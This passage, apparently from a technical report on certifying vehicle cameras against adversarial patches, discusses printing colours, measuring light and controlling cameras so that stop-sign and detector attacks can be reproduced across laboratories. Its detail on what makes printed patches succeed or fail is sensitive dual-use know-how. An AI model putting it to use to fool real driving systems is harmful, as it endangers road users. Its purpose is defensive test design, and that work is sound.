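| Blue | 0.18, 0.22, 0.58 | 0.51 |

The distance to the printed blue is √(0.18² + 0.22² + 0.42²) = 0.51. This is the smallest of the four distances, so the pixel adds 0.51 to the score. If the optimiser changes the colour to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the pixel adds only 0.03.

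A low score is limited evidence that a patch will print accurately. Shrestha and colleagues point out that researchers usually take the palette from a generic list instead of measuring the printer they will use. The score is also a total over all pixels, so a patch can score well even if the colours in one important area are far from printable. It treats each pixel separately, so it ignores ink spreading between neighbouring pixels, and it also ignores gloss, lighting and the camera. A low score also doesn't mean that the printer will produce the colour specified in the file, because even a colour well within the gamut can come out wrong if someone chooses the wrong profile.

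The evidence on whether the score helps is mixed. *DOEPatch* (2023) describes patches that were computed with a palette of 30 printable colours and printed on white cotton T-shirts, and it attributes a large reduction in colour loss to the score. In contrast, *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) reports that its printed patches never raised the detector's confidence in a false stop sign above 0.5. The paper attributes this to the restricted range of colours, although a printed patch can be weak for other reasons.

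Shrestha and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison in simulation. They computed two kinds of patch with identical settings except for the available colours. One kind used an evenly spaced set of digital colours, and the other used the measured range of colours their printer could produce. The printable colours made the attack stronger on three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, but weaker on a segmentation model that takes text prompts and on two of four detectors.

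The particular hues seem to matter more than how vivid the colours are. Three palettes with the same number of colours and nearly the same lightness and chroma, but different hues, gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% on one model. Each palette had only one run, but the spread was three times what Shrestha and colleagues saw when they repeated a run with a different random seed.

### What printing did to two sets of patches

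Biton and colleagues compared digital patch files with their prints. They computed patches for a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, using a different attack for each of two detectors. They printed the patches as stickers on heavy 300 g/m² paper with a Xerox Versant 280, a print-shop machine that costs about $35,000. The table shows the detectors' average confidence in the true object, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

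| Detector | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Printing weakened the patch more for some objects than for others. YOLOv3's confidence in the cup was 0.97 without a patch, 0.24 with the digital patch and 0.58 with the printed sticker, so the sticker had about half the digital patch's effect. For the stop sign, the figures were 1.00, 0.82 and 0.99, so the sticker had almost no effect.

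To find the cause, Biton and colleagues photographed three printed patches with a phone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera, then compared the photographs with the files. On average, 99.34% of the pixels had changed. This percentage is a poor measure of the size of the change or the harm it did, because a pixel counts as changed if its value differs at all. A shift of one step on the 0-to-255 scale counts as much as a blue that has turned grey. Even between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart, 78% of the pixels differed. The largest change to any pixel was 221 steps on average, but this describes only the worst pixel, and a slight misalignment at a sharp edge could produce it.

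The photographs also combine the effects of ink, light and camera. Using an expensive printer clearly did not prevent the loss in these patches, but the experiment does not show how much of that loss came from the print. Someone would have to measure the stickers themselves to find out.

One colour caused much of the trouble in the tests reported in *GRAPHITE* (2020), the preprint describing the attack that the Joint Research Centre later rebuilt. Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues put three sets of stickers on a real stop sign, meant to make a classifier report a 30 km/h limit, a pedestrian sign or a "turn left ahead" sign. They photographed each set 70 times in each of three lighting conditions. The first two attacks worked in at least 85.7% of photographs in every condition and in all the outdoor photographs. The third worked in 80% of simulated views, but in only 55.7% of the indoor photographs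 and none of the outdoor ones.

The third design had a blue area over the letter P, and the blue looked very different in the photographs than in the file. When Feng and colleagues digitally darkened the outdoor photographs, the success rate rose from 0% to 52.9%. In a drive-by video, lowering the brightness and raising the contrast increased the success rate from 19% to 47.6% of frames.

The researchers name two causes for the attack's complete failure outdoors: blue was harder to print than other colours, and their simulation had handled sun glare badly. Their correction cannot show how much each cause contributed, because they changed the photographs and not the print. The attack worked in more than half of the indoor photographs, so the misprinted blue alone cannot explain the outdoor failure.

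Their simulation of light used gamma correction, which raises each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a chosen power. Since 0 and 1 stay the same whatever the power, the simulated changes of light never altered a pure blue of 0, 0, 1, and the optimiser was not penalised for using it. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) describes a method that also multiplies the values by a brightness factor, so pure blue can become darker. Its red and green values still stay at 0, whereas a real printed blue reflects some red and green light.

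Feng and colleagues found that the limited palette imposed by a non-printability term often made it too hard to find a good attack.

### Modelling the printer and camera together

Some later researchers measure how colours change between the file and the photograph, and account for this when optimising the patch. *TRAP* (2026), which describes an attack on robot-control models, uses a fairly simple version. The researchers printed a board of reference colours, photographed it and trained a small neural network to predict the photographed colour from the digital one. They then passed the patch through this network during optimisation, so that the optimisation used colours close to those the camera would record.

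A network of this kind corrects colours but not blur or printing texture. Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025), in *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, trained two larger image-generating networks to imitate the whole printing and scanning process. One needs pairs of digital and scanned images that line up pixel by pixel, while the other can learn from unmatched sets. They added these simulators to the simulated views in expectation over transformation. This raised the success rate against a licence plate detector even when a phone camera, rather than a scanner, captured the print. However, they photographed printed pictures rather than plates mounted on a car.

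Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, printed a sheet of six pictures on a Canon office laser printer, photographed it with an iPhone 13 Pro and gave the photographed pictures to a classifier. A program used the classifier's errors on the photographs to adjust the digital pictures, assuming that making a pixel brighter in the file also makes it brighter in the photograph. They then printed the adjusted pictures and repeated the process, using 113 printouts in the whole experiment.

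With changes of at most 4 steps per pixel, an ordinary repeated-step attack made the classifier get all six pictures wrong when it saw the files, but only three wrong when it saw photographs of the prints. The version with real prints had the opposite result, with all six wrong in the photographs and three wrong in the files. Six pictures are very few, and Xu and colleagues changed whole pictures rather than adding a patch. Still, the reversal suggests that an attack fitted to one printer and camera can work less well elsewhere, even on the original digital file.

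This is a problem for a reference test because a patch fitted to the first laboratory's printer and phone might be weaker when printed on another printer, and the test depends on the car's camera, not the phone's. A laboratory could instead measure several printers, restrict the patch to colours that all of them can produce, and simulate a range of cameras.

### How much colour error an attack tolerates

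A laboratory needs to know how far a printed colour can drift before the attack becomes noticeably weaker. Shao (2023) comes closest to answering this in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, by adding artificial errors to patches and testing them digitally on 1,000 images. The target was an image classifier with the same design as the one used to compute the patches, but trained separately. The table shows the share of images in which the attack worked. The first row is an ordinary, vivid patch, and the other two are paler patches with a restricted range of brightness.

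| Brightness range | Unchanged | 10% random drift | 15% | 20% | Uniform colour shift | Slight blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 89.4% | 87.6% | 85.9% | 83.3% | 90.8% | 47.8% |
| 0.35 | 89.5% | 84.2% | 77.6% | 67.2% | 87.9% | 22.7% |
| 0.24 | 74.2% | 68.6% | 43.2% | 27.3% | 75.3% | 10.1% |

Shao's conclusion that patches resist colour errors holds for the vivid patch, but the palest one lost nearly two-thirds of its success rate at 20% colour drift. Since printing also narrows the range from dark to light, a printed patch may be more sensitive to these errors than its digital file. Blur weakened the patches far more than any colour error did, so a laboratory that checks only colour could miss a worse fault, such as blur from ink spreading on absorbent paper.

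These percentages do not translate into a Delta E tolerance. Shao changed red, green and blue values at random, while a printer tends to shift every area of the same colour in the same direction. Shrestha and colleagues measured both Delta E and success rates, but they did not print one patch with increasing colour errors to find how much error made the attack fail. None of the studies discussed here links a Delta E tolerance to a change in success rate.

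A laboratory could run that experiment itself by printing the same patch several times with deliberate errors of, say, 2, 4, 8 and 16 Delta E units, shifting the colours in different directions. It would then photograph each version under fixed conditions and test it on the reference model. The tolerance would be the largest error that keeps the success rate within an agreed margin. Until someone does this, any tolerance in a test method is a judgement about what printers can achieve, with no evidence that errors within it leave the verdict unchanged.

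### Measuring one blue

A spectrophotometer lights a small area of the print and measures how much light comes back at each wavelength. Its software usually converts the reading to three numbers: *L\** for lightness, *a\** for the position between green and red, and *b\** for the position between blue and yellow. The oldest Delta E formula, from 1976, is the straight-line distance between two such points:

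$$\Delta E_{76} = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}$$

Pure blue in an ordinary screen image has values of about 29.6, 68.3 and −112.0 under the printing industry's standard light. If the printed area measures 26, 20 and −48, the differences are 3.6, 48.3 and 64.0, and the 1976 formula gives a Delta E of about 80.

That number exaggerates the difference because people are less sensitive to changes between vivid colours. Delta E 2000 corrects for this by splitting the difference into lightness, chroma and hue, and dividing each part by a weight (*S*) that depends on the colours:

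$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\right)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}$$

*R<sub>T</sub>* is a correction that matters mainly for blues. For these two colours, the weighted differences are −2.71 in lightness, −15.46 in chroma and −8.09 in hue, and *R<sub>T</sub>* is −0.93. Delta E is √(7.3 + 239.0 + 65.4 − 116.3), or about 14. The same pair of colours has a Delta E of 80 or 14 depending on the formula, so a tolerance is meaningless unless the formula is given with it.

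No adjustment will bring this printer much closer to the blue in the file, so a tolerance based on the file would reject every print. The laboratory should compare new prints with the measured colours of an approved reference print. If a second print measures 27, 17 and −46, it differs from the first by only 1.5 on the CIEDE2000 formula, although both are far from the blue in the file.

Delta E 2000 measures how different two colours look to a person under one standard light. A camera's colour sensitivity differs from a person's, and two prints that match under one lamp can differ under another. The laboratory should therefore keep the reading for every wavelength as well as the three colour values.

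### A production procedure

Some of this work has to come before the laboratory freezes its master file, because removing unprintable colours changes the patch.

1. **Measure the printer.** Print a colour chart on the material chosen for the test, measure it, and compute the patch using only colours that the printer can produce. Keep colour values away from 0 and 1, where gamma correction has no effect.

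2. **Print the patch and its checks together.** Fix the profile, rendering intent, resolution and material, and turn off automatic scaling and image enhancement. Put a strip of the patch's main colours, a row of greys and a set of fine lines beside the patch on the same sheet. The strip shows colour drift, and the lines show blur. Print the control article in the same job. In the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, between half and nine-tenths of the raw success against detectors came from having any object of that size there, so a control made from different paper could distort the comparison.

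3. **Measure after a fixed drying time.** Ink can change colour as it dries. Take several readings in each large area of the patch and note the instrument, its settings and the backing behind the sheet, since thin paper lets some of the backing show through.

4. **Set a tolerance for each region.** An average over the whole patch could hide a fault like the blue area over the P. The laboratory can change one region at a time in the digital file, see how much the success rate on the reference model falls, and allow less error where the fall is steep.

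5. **Check the gloss.** A glossy patch can have deeper blacks but may reflect the sun or a lamp straight into the camera. Measure it with a gloss meter at a stated angle, and compare it with the reference print. A laminate that protects the ink also changes the gloss, so apply it before taking the final colour readings.

6. **Mount and measure the patch.** Fix it to a stiff, flat backing or directly to the sign without bubbles. Record its distance from two edges of the sign, its rotation and the largest gap beneath a straight edge laid across it. Measure the finished object, even if the drawing is correct. Shrestha and colleagues reassembled a printed frame of position markers wrongly, giving it a width-to-height ratio of 0.55 instead of 1.00, and could not use it to work out the camera's position.

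7. **Track ageing.** Sunlight fades inks at different rates, and moisture can lift or wrinkle paper. Store articles flat and in the dark, log their hours outdoors, and repeat the colour readings before and after each series of runs. Retire an article when any region drifts out of tolerance.

8. **Keep a batch record.** Give each article a number and record the file version, printer, ink and material lots, print settings, date, operator and all the measurements. Keep one unused article from each batch for comparison.

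Mounting errors may matter less than colour or blur, at least for some attacks. In the Joint Research Centre's simulations, changing only the patch, for example by rotating it slightly, weakened the attack only slightly. Recording the patch's position still takes little effort, and it lets another laboratory rule out position as the cause of a different result.

### Patches on retroreflective signs

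Road signs usually have a face of retroreflective sheeting, which contains glass beads or tiny prisms that send light back towards its source. This makes the sign look bright in a car's headlights at night. Ordinary paper scatters light in all directions, so a paper patch that blends in by day can look like a dark shape on a bright sign after sunset. The camera then records a different pattern from the one in the file, and an attack computed for daylight may fail or have some other effect.

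An attacker could also print on retroreflective film. Transparent inks let light from the headlights reach the film's beads or prisms and return, while opaque inks block it. A laboratory therefore has to decide whether it is testing a paper sticker or a printed retroreflective one, and treat the two as different test articles. Checking the night-time appearance requires a retroreflectometer, which measures, at set angles, how much light returns towards its source for each lux that arrives. A spectrophotometer does not measure this returning light.

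Standards already cover the sign underneath. ASTM D4956 in the United States specifies retroreflective sheeting for traffic control, and EN 12899-1 in Europe covers fixed road signs. Both set minimum values for returned light by sheeting class and colour, limits on daytime colour, and weathering requirements. A test method can cite them instead of defining its own sign.

Sheeting standards set minimums for returned light, so two compliant signs can differ in brightness at night. Their colour limits apply to standard sign colours such as red, white and yellow, and set no tolerance for printing a patch with dozens of other colours. The laboratory should name the edition of the standard and the sheeting's class, manufacturer and lot, and measure the sheeting with and without the patch.

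### Sending the file or sending the patch

A certification scheme could send each laboratory the master file, or have one print shop make all the test articles and distribute them.

Sending each laboratory the file to print is cheap and quick. Each laboratory can replace a damaged patch the same day, and no single supplier can hold up the tests. But differences between printers then become part of each laboratory's bias, and more runs with the same print will not remove that bias. Strict colour tolerances would reduce the problem, although nobody yet knows how strict they need to be.

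Central printing removes most of that variation because all the laboratories receive articles from one batch, with the same ink, material and finish. But if the whole batch is weak, every laboratory may pass the same vulnerable car, and comparing their results will not reveal the mistake. The print shop should therefore test samples from each batch on the reference model before sending any out. Each laboratory should repeat the colour readings when the articles arrive, since heat, bending or damp can change a patch in transit.

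Central printing is the better choice for tests that decide whether a car passes, at least until someone establishes a tolerance. Local printing is useful in a trial of the method, where each laboratory compares its own print with a central one on the reference model. If the results agree across several laboratories and printers, the scheme could safely switch to sending the file for laboratories to print.

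## Specifying and measuring the light

Two laboratories can receive test articles from the same batch and still show their cameras different patterns, because they light the articles differently. Some recent papers describe the light too loosely to reproduce. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes tests of 30 types of printed patch at five light intensities, but labels them 1 to 5 without giving readings in lux, so another laboratory cannot match them. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) sorts its videos of patched cars into sun and shade. In a car park, one type of patch scored 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746 on the paper's measure of detector confidence, but the vehicles and the light both varied, so these scores do not show how much the light mattered.

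A usable specification covers illuminance, luminance, spectrum, colour temperature, direction, uniformity and flicker.

### From lux to luminance

A lux meter measures the light arriving at a sign (illuminance), while a camera records the light leaving it (luminance). For a perfectly matt surface, which looks equally bright from every angle, the two are linked by

$$L = \frac{\rho E}{\pi}$$

where *E* is the illuminance in lux, *ρ* the reflectance (the share of the arriving light that the surface sends back) and *L* the luminance in candela per square metre. The π comes from adding up the light that leaves in every direction in front of the surface:

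$$\int_0^{2\pi}\!\!\int_0^{\pi/2} L\cos\theta\,\sin\theta\;d\theta\,d\varphi = \pi L$$

The factor cos *θ* accounts for the surface looking narrower from the side. The total has to equal *ρE*, the amount of light the surface reflects.

At 61 lux, white paper with a reflectance of 0.8 has a luminance of 0.8 × 61 / π, or about 16 cd/m². The table compares the paper with a dark ink that reflects 4%.

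| Light | Illuminance (lux) | White paper (cd/m²) | Dark ink (cd/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very dim room | 4 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Street lighting | 19 | 4.8 | 0.24 |
| Dim room | 61 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Dull daylight | 2,000 | 510 | 25 |
| Sunny afternoon | 27,500 | 7,000 | 350 |

The paper is about 450 times as bright on the sunny afternoon as in the room at 61 lux, but it is always 20 times as bright as the ink. More light therefore doesn't change the pattern's contrast, as long as the camera can record both the lightest and darkest areas.

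The reading also depends on which way the meter faces. At noon on the shortest day, the sun is about 20 degrees above the horizon in Graz and 31 degrees in Nagoya. If meters lying flat on the ground measure the same direct sunlight in both cities, an upright sign in Graz gets about 1.7 times as much of it as one in Nagoya, provided that both signs face the same way relative to the sun. A laboratory should therefore hold the meter flat against the sign.

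The formula does not work for retroreflective sheeting at night. If a car's headlights put 0.5 lux on a distant sign, and the sheeting returns 250 cd/m² towards the car for each lux, the sheeting has a luminance of 125 cd/m². White paper in the same beam has a luminance of 0.13 cd/m².

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* describes a test in a lighting-controlled laboratory, with life-sized cardboard cut-outs of people and patches shown on a digital screen. Using a screen removes the variation between prints. But the screen emits its own light, so dimming the lamps darkens the cut-out and leaves the patch almost as bright as before. Testers can use this set-up to compare patches, but not to measure how a printed patch responds to a change in lighting.

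### Why the same lux can give different colours

A lux meter reduces the spectrum to one number, weighted by the sensitivity of the human eye. Two lamps with very different spectra can therefore give the same reading, and prints that match under one lamp may not match under the other, an effect called metamerism.

A simplified example with invented numbers uses two red prints that differ only in how they reflect orange light at 590 nanometres and deep red light at 650. The camera's red channel responds equally to both wavelengths. Daylight supplies 1 unit of light at each wavelength, while a white LED supplies 1.4 units at 590 nanometres and 0.6 at 650, since many white LEDs emit little deep red.

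| Print | Reflectance at 590 nm | Reflectance at 650 nm | Red signal in daylight | Red signal under the LED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| B | 20% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.64 |

In daylight the two prints give the same signal. Under the LED, print A gives 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.96 and print B gives 0.64, so A's red-channel signal is 50% higher. A colour check based on daylight would have passed both prints.

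Metamerism is most likely when laboratories print their own patches with different inks. Printing all the patches in one place avoids most of it, but even a single print changes colour under different lamps, so the laboratories still need lamps with similar spectra.

Colour temperature roughly describes a lamp's spectrum. It is the temperature, in kelvin, at which an ideal glowing body would come closest to the lamp's colour. Daylight is usually around 5,500 to 6,500 K, and a warm household bulb is around 2,700 K. Two lamps can have the same colour temperature of 4,500 K even if one combines a blue LED with a yellow phosphor and the other mixes red, green and blue LEDs. White paper would look much the same under both, but a saturated ink might look different.

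Lamps can also flicker too quickly for an ordinary lux meter to show, because the meter averages over many flashes. Many dimmable LEDs switch on and off hundreds of times a second and look dimmer when they spend more of the time off. Suppose a lamp is on for 1.25 milliseconds in every 5. A camera that exposes each frame for 20 milliseconds always collects four flashes' worth of light. With an exposure of 1 millisecond, it may catch a flash in one frame and darkness in the next.

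### Glare and uneven light

Some light bounces off the surface of a print without reaching the ink, so it keeps the colour of the lamp. If this glare adds 5 percentage points of reflection everywhere on the patch, a white area rises from 80% to 85% and a dark one from 4% to 9%, and the contrast between them falls from 20:1 to about 9:1. The glare also makes colours fade. For an ink that reflects 30% of blue light and 4% of red light, it cuts the blue-to-red ratio from 7.5 to about 3.9. A lux meter does not detect this because it measures the light falling on the sign, which has not changed.

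A glossy surface concentrates this reflection in one direction, like a mirror. If the camera is straight in front of the sign and the lamps stand 45 degrees to either side, the reflections miss the camera. Tilting the sign by 3 degrees turns the reflections by 6 degrees.

On a track, the camera's angle to the sign changes during each run. If the sign is 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, the angle grows from about 6 degrees at 30 metres to 17 degrees at 10 metres, so a sign without glare at the start may have glare when the car is close. The laboratory should check several points along the path by aiming a luminance meter at a white and a black area of the sign from the camera's position. If the ratio of the white reading to the black reading drops, there is glare.

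Uneven light can cause errors without any patch. *Natural Light Can Also Be Dangerous* (Hsiao, 2024) treats light falling on a traffic sign as an attack that can mislead a classifier by itself. A bright spot or the edge of a shadow on the test article could do the same by accident. The control article therefore has to stand in the same place as the test article, under the same light, or the laboratory may blame the patch for an error that the light caused.

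### How much light mattered in experiments

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh tested how the brightness and colour of light affect adversarial patches. They arranged a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person indoors, and lit them with a colour-changing IKEA LED lamp. Their main patch, printed on ordinary paper, took up a quarter of the image's width. It was meant to stop YOLOv3 from detecting objects elsewhere in the scene, without covering them. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when the patch works better.

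Their light sensor read between 4 and 61 lux. They fixed the camera's exposure time so that the camera could not compensate for changes in light, choosing a setting that gave a natural-looking picture at 15 cd/m². Dimming the light made little difference to how well the patch worked. When they brightened the light until the image clipped (pixels reached their maximum value), the detector did as well as it did with no patch. Clipping can erase a pattern because white and pale yellow, for example, may both become white. In the digital version of the experiment, the patch worked equally well at every brightness.

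The reported light levels are hard to reconcile. By the formula above, white paper needs about 59 lux to reach 15 cd/m², and anything darker needs more. The natural-looking exposure should have been near the top of the 4 to 61 lux range, leaving hardly any room to overexpose the picture. Perhaps the sensor was somewhere darker than the objects. Schack and colleagues noticed a mismatch between the readings in the room and the light levels they calculated from the images, and rescaled the range to 68–243 lux. Another laboratory that set its lamps to 61 lux at the patch might not reproduce the failure.

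For the colour tests, the researchers took the lamp's hue from its phone app instead of measuring it. The patch failed at hues between 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel, roughly from sky blue to magenta, although the detector performed consistently at all hues. Changing the hue digitally weakened the patch only slightly, and at different hues (150 to 200 degrees). They also trained a small neural network to find the digital colour change that best matched the real coloured light. In one matched pair of images, the detector scored 0.40 under the real light and 0.14 in the digital copy, so the simulation made the patch look much stronger than it was.

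A likely reason is that red ink has almost nothing to reflect under blue light, so it looks black and merges with any black areas next to it. A digital hue shift turns the red into another colour that still stands out from black. Schack and colleagues suggest that the detector's training images may also contribute, because they mostly have yellow and green hues, with red and violet missing.

The brightness and hue tests in *Breaking the Illusion* were repeated with a second webcam to make sure the results were not specific to one camera. A longer version of the paper reports that most of the findings also apply to a patch that has to overlap its target. The evidence still comes from one indoor scene, and changing the lamp's hue also changed its brightness, so the effects of hue and brightness are partly mixed.

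Light had much less effect on two of the three sticker designs that Feng and colleagues put on a stop sign for GRAPHITE. Each set of 70 photographs included five from each of 14 positions, 5 to 40 feet from the sign. The table shows how often each attack worked.

| What the classifier should report | Indoors, lights off | Indoors, lights on | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h limit | 92.9% | 94.3% | 100% |
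| Pedestrian sign | 97.1% | 85.7% | 100% |

The classifier recognised the clean sign in at least 95.7% of photographs in each kind of light, so the light alone did not cause these errors. The largest indoor difference, for the pedestrian sign, is 8 photographs out of 70. Photographs from the same position are likely to give the same result, so two awkward positions could account for this difference.

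The Joint Research Centre's qualitative test of the same attack also suggested that light matters less than angle or distance. In Hamon and Junklewitz's simulations, however, brightening the image reduced average robustness from 0.70 to 0.35, while darkening it reduced robustness only to 0.54. This fits the patch results in *Breaking the Illusion*.

Differences in camera exposure could explain much of the disagreement. Automatic exposure makes dim and bright scenes look similar, which Schack and colleagues deliberately prevented. If the other two groups left their cameras on automatic, as most people do, switching the room lights on or off would have changed their pictures much less.

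The attacks also differed in the lighting changes they allowed for. Feng and colleagues computed their stickers with gamma values from 1/3.5 to 3.5, which map a mid-grey of 0.5 to values between 0.82 and 0.09. This prepared the stickers for a wide range of ordinary brightness, although gamma correction cannot reproduce clipping. Their third design, with its troublesome blue area, still failed outdoors. None of their tests used strongly coloured light like that from the IKEA lamp, which drivers rarely encounter on a road.

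These results suggest that the amount of light matters little as long as the camera can record the whole pattern. Overexposure or a change in the colour of the light can destroy the attack. A laboratory should therefore focus more on controlling spectrum, glare and clipping than on keeping lux within a very narrow tolerance.

### Lighting rules in current vehicle tests

Existing vehicle tests have rules for light, but not for testing adversarial attacks. Euro NCAP, Europe's voluntary safety-rating programme, uses its protocol *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) to test whether cars brake for dummy vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Daylight tests need more than 2,000 lux of even natural light, with no strong shadows across the test area except those of the car and the target. In direct sunlight, the car may not drive towards the sun or away from it. Testers record the illuminance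 at the start of each test if possible, and at least every 30 minutes.

The protocol sets no upper limit on daylight. One laboratory could test under cloud at 2,000 lux and another in full sun at 100,000 lux, where white paper would be 50 times as bright. The difference may not matter much for a dummy pedestrian, but it could make a printed patch look very different.

The night rules are much tighter. Euro NCAP's *Testing at low ambient light conditions* (2025) calls for LED street lamps that give an average of 19 ± 3 lux at 11 points along the car's path. For pedestrians crossing from the far side, two extra lamps raise this to 25 ± 5 lux. With all the lamps off, the background must be below 1 lux. The lamps must have a colour temperature of 4,500 ± 1,000 K and must not dazzle the car's sensors. Testers measure the light before and after a complete series, using a calibrated meter with an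 error below 5%.

A second laboratory could rebuild this lighting fairly closely, because the document also gives example lamps, with their height, spacing and angle. But it leaves gaps for a patch test. The meter sits on the ground, so it does not measure the light on an upright sign. The document also sets no limit on flicker. It allows any lamp from 3,500 to 5,500 K without specifying a spectrum, so two compliant laboratories could see the metamerism described above.

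Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) also includes a test with deliberate glare, in which a stopped oncoming car shines its low beam while a dummy pedestrian crosses a street-lit road at night. It specifies the oncoming car's position but not how much light should reach the camera, so different headlights could produce different amounts of glare.

Rules for speed-limit recognition are more relevant to patch tests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) covers systems that read speed-limit signs and inform the driver. It treats sun glare as a temporary obstruction of the sensor, for which the car need not show a failure warning. The recognition requirement applies to signs without significant damage, such as fading, reduced retroreflectivity or vandalism, so it probably doesn't cover a sign with an adversarial patch.

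The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) news item *Euro NCAP* (2026) reports that the rating programme now checks speed-limit information on real roads as well as on test tracks. Light varies realistically on real roads, but two laboratories cannot reproduce the same variation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025) records a German proposal at the United Nations for work on emergency braking for pedestrians at night, so UN rules may eventually cover darkness in more detail too.

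### An indoor rig or a track

Wang and colleagues were stricter about daylight than Euro NCAP, with a band of 25,000 to 30,000 lux (27,500 lux ± 9%). White paper would have a luminance of about 6,400 cd/m² at the bottom of that band and 7,600 cd/m² at the top, a difference most cameras can handle easily.

The lux band did not control the direction of the light. The tests ran between 1 and 4 p.m., and in that time the sun moves about 45 degrees along its path, enough to add or remove glare on a glossy sign while the meter reading stays within the band. It is also unclear how another laboratory should point its meter to find the same light. A meter can read around 100,000 lux when it faces a clear midday sun and much less when turned away.

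An indoor rig solves both problems because the lamps stay where they are. The laboratory can repeat the same light on any day and change one property at a time to see how it affects the attack. But ordinary lamps are far weaker than the sun. The brightest setting in *Breaking the Illusion* was about 1/450 of the light in the car tests, so a fixed exposure suited to one would be useless for the other. Most laboratories also lack a hall long enough for a car to approach a sign from 50 metres.

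The rig is better than the track for comparing test articles and checking that each patch still fools the reference model. Track tests should decide whether a car passes, because there the car can approach the sign as it would on a road, with its camera working in real daylight. The laboratory should also run the reference model on the track, since a patch that worked on the rig may fail in sunlight.

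### A proposed specification

The figures below are a proposal and do not come from an existing standard. "Agreed" means that the participating laboratories have settled on the value beforehand.

| Quantity | Indoor rig | Track in daylight | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illuminance on the sign's face | 2,000 lux ± 10% | Agreed value ± 10% | Calibrated lux meter, flat against the sign |
| Uniformity | Lowest of nine readings at least 90% of the highest | Same, with no shadow edge on the sign | Lux meter |
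| Luminance | White and black reference areas within 10% of agreed values | White-to-black ratio within 10% of agreed value | Luminance meter at the camera's position |
| Spectrum | Within 10% of the agreed lamp in each 20-nanometre band | Record before and after each session | Spectroradiometer, which measures light at each wavelength |
| Colour temperature | 5,000 ± 200 K | 5,000 to 6,500 K | Spectroradiometer |
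| Direction | Lamps 45 ± 2 degrees to either side of the sign | Sun 30 to 60 degrees from the line straight out from the sign | Angle gauge; compass and solar tables |
| Flicker | Less than 5% variation above or below the average | No limit needed | Fast light sensor and oscilloscope |

The 10% tolerance for illuminance allows for a meter error of up to 5%, and Wang and colleagues kept illuminance within a slightly narrower band outdoors. The indoor value of 2,000 lux matches the bottom of Euro NCAP's daylight range, and ordinary studio lamps can reach it. The tolerances for spectrum, direction and flicker are guesses that would have to be checked in a trial. A laboratory could move one quantity at a time to the edge of its range and measure the attack's success rate on the reference model.

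Luminance readings deserve particular attention because they combine the effects of the print, the lamps and the glare. If the illuminance is right but the white-to-black luminance ratio is wrong, the laboratory should look for a reflection or a faulty print. It should take luminance readings at several distances along the car's path, and photograph a row of grey patches beside the sign to check for clipping.

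For night tests, the laboratory could start from Euro NCAP's street lighting and add readings on the sign. Euro NCAP measures with the vehicle's lights off, but a retroreflective sign gets most of its brightness from the headlights. The laboratory should therefore measure the sign's luminance again with the headlights on, with the meter as close to the car's camera as possible.

On the track, a lux meter should log the light throughout each run, since a reading every 30 minutes can miss a passing cloud. If the light leaves the agreed range, the laboratory should discard the run and repeat it. It has to apply this rule whether or not the attack worked, because otherwise it could use the light as an excuse to discard unwanted results.

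## Controlling the camera and its processing

Two laboratories that use the same test article and the same lamps can still give a recognition model different pictures, because their cameras turn light into pixels differently. A laboratory cannot check its camera with the unaltered control article alone. When Xu and colleagues printed and photographed six unaltered pictures, the classifier recognised the same five as it had in the digital files, but the same printer and camera made several of their attacks fail.

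### From the lens to the model

*A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) simulates the main colour steps of an image signal processor with one formula:

$$I = \Gamma\big(M \cdot (D(R) \odot g)\big)$$

*R* is the raw sensor data. *D* is demosaicing, which fills in missing colours, and *g* holds the white-balance gains, one multiplier for each colour. The matrix *M* converts the camera's colours to standard ones, and *Γ* is gamma compression, which brightens the darker values. Real processors also reduce noise, map tones and sharpen. The lens and sensor affect the image before these steps, and compression and resizing usually follow them.

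A lens slightly blurs the picture, which mixes neighbouring colours in a fine pattern, and bends it towards the edges. A car's windscreen adds some blur and distortion too. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, tested patches on a small research car. To allow for distortion, they measured how the car's camera bends straight lines and bent their training pictures in the same way.

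Each pixel on a camera's sensor sits under a colour filter and measures only one colour. Commonly, half the filters are green, a quarter are red and a quarter are blue. Some car cameras replace the green and blue filters with clear ones to collect more light at night. These cameras cannot distinguish a green area from a blue one if both reflect the same total amount of light, so a patch that relies on that contrast may appear in the image as a single uniform area.

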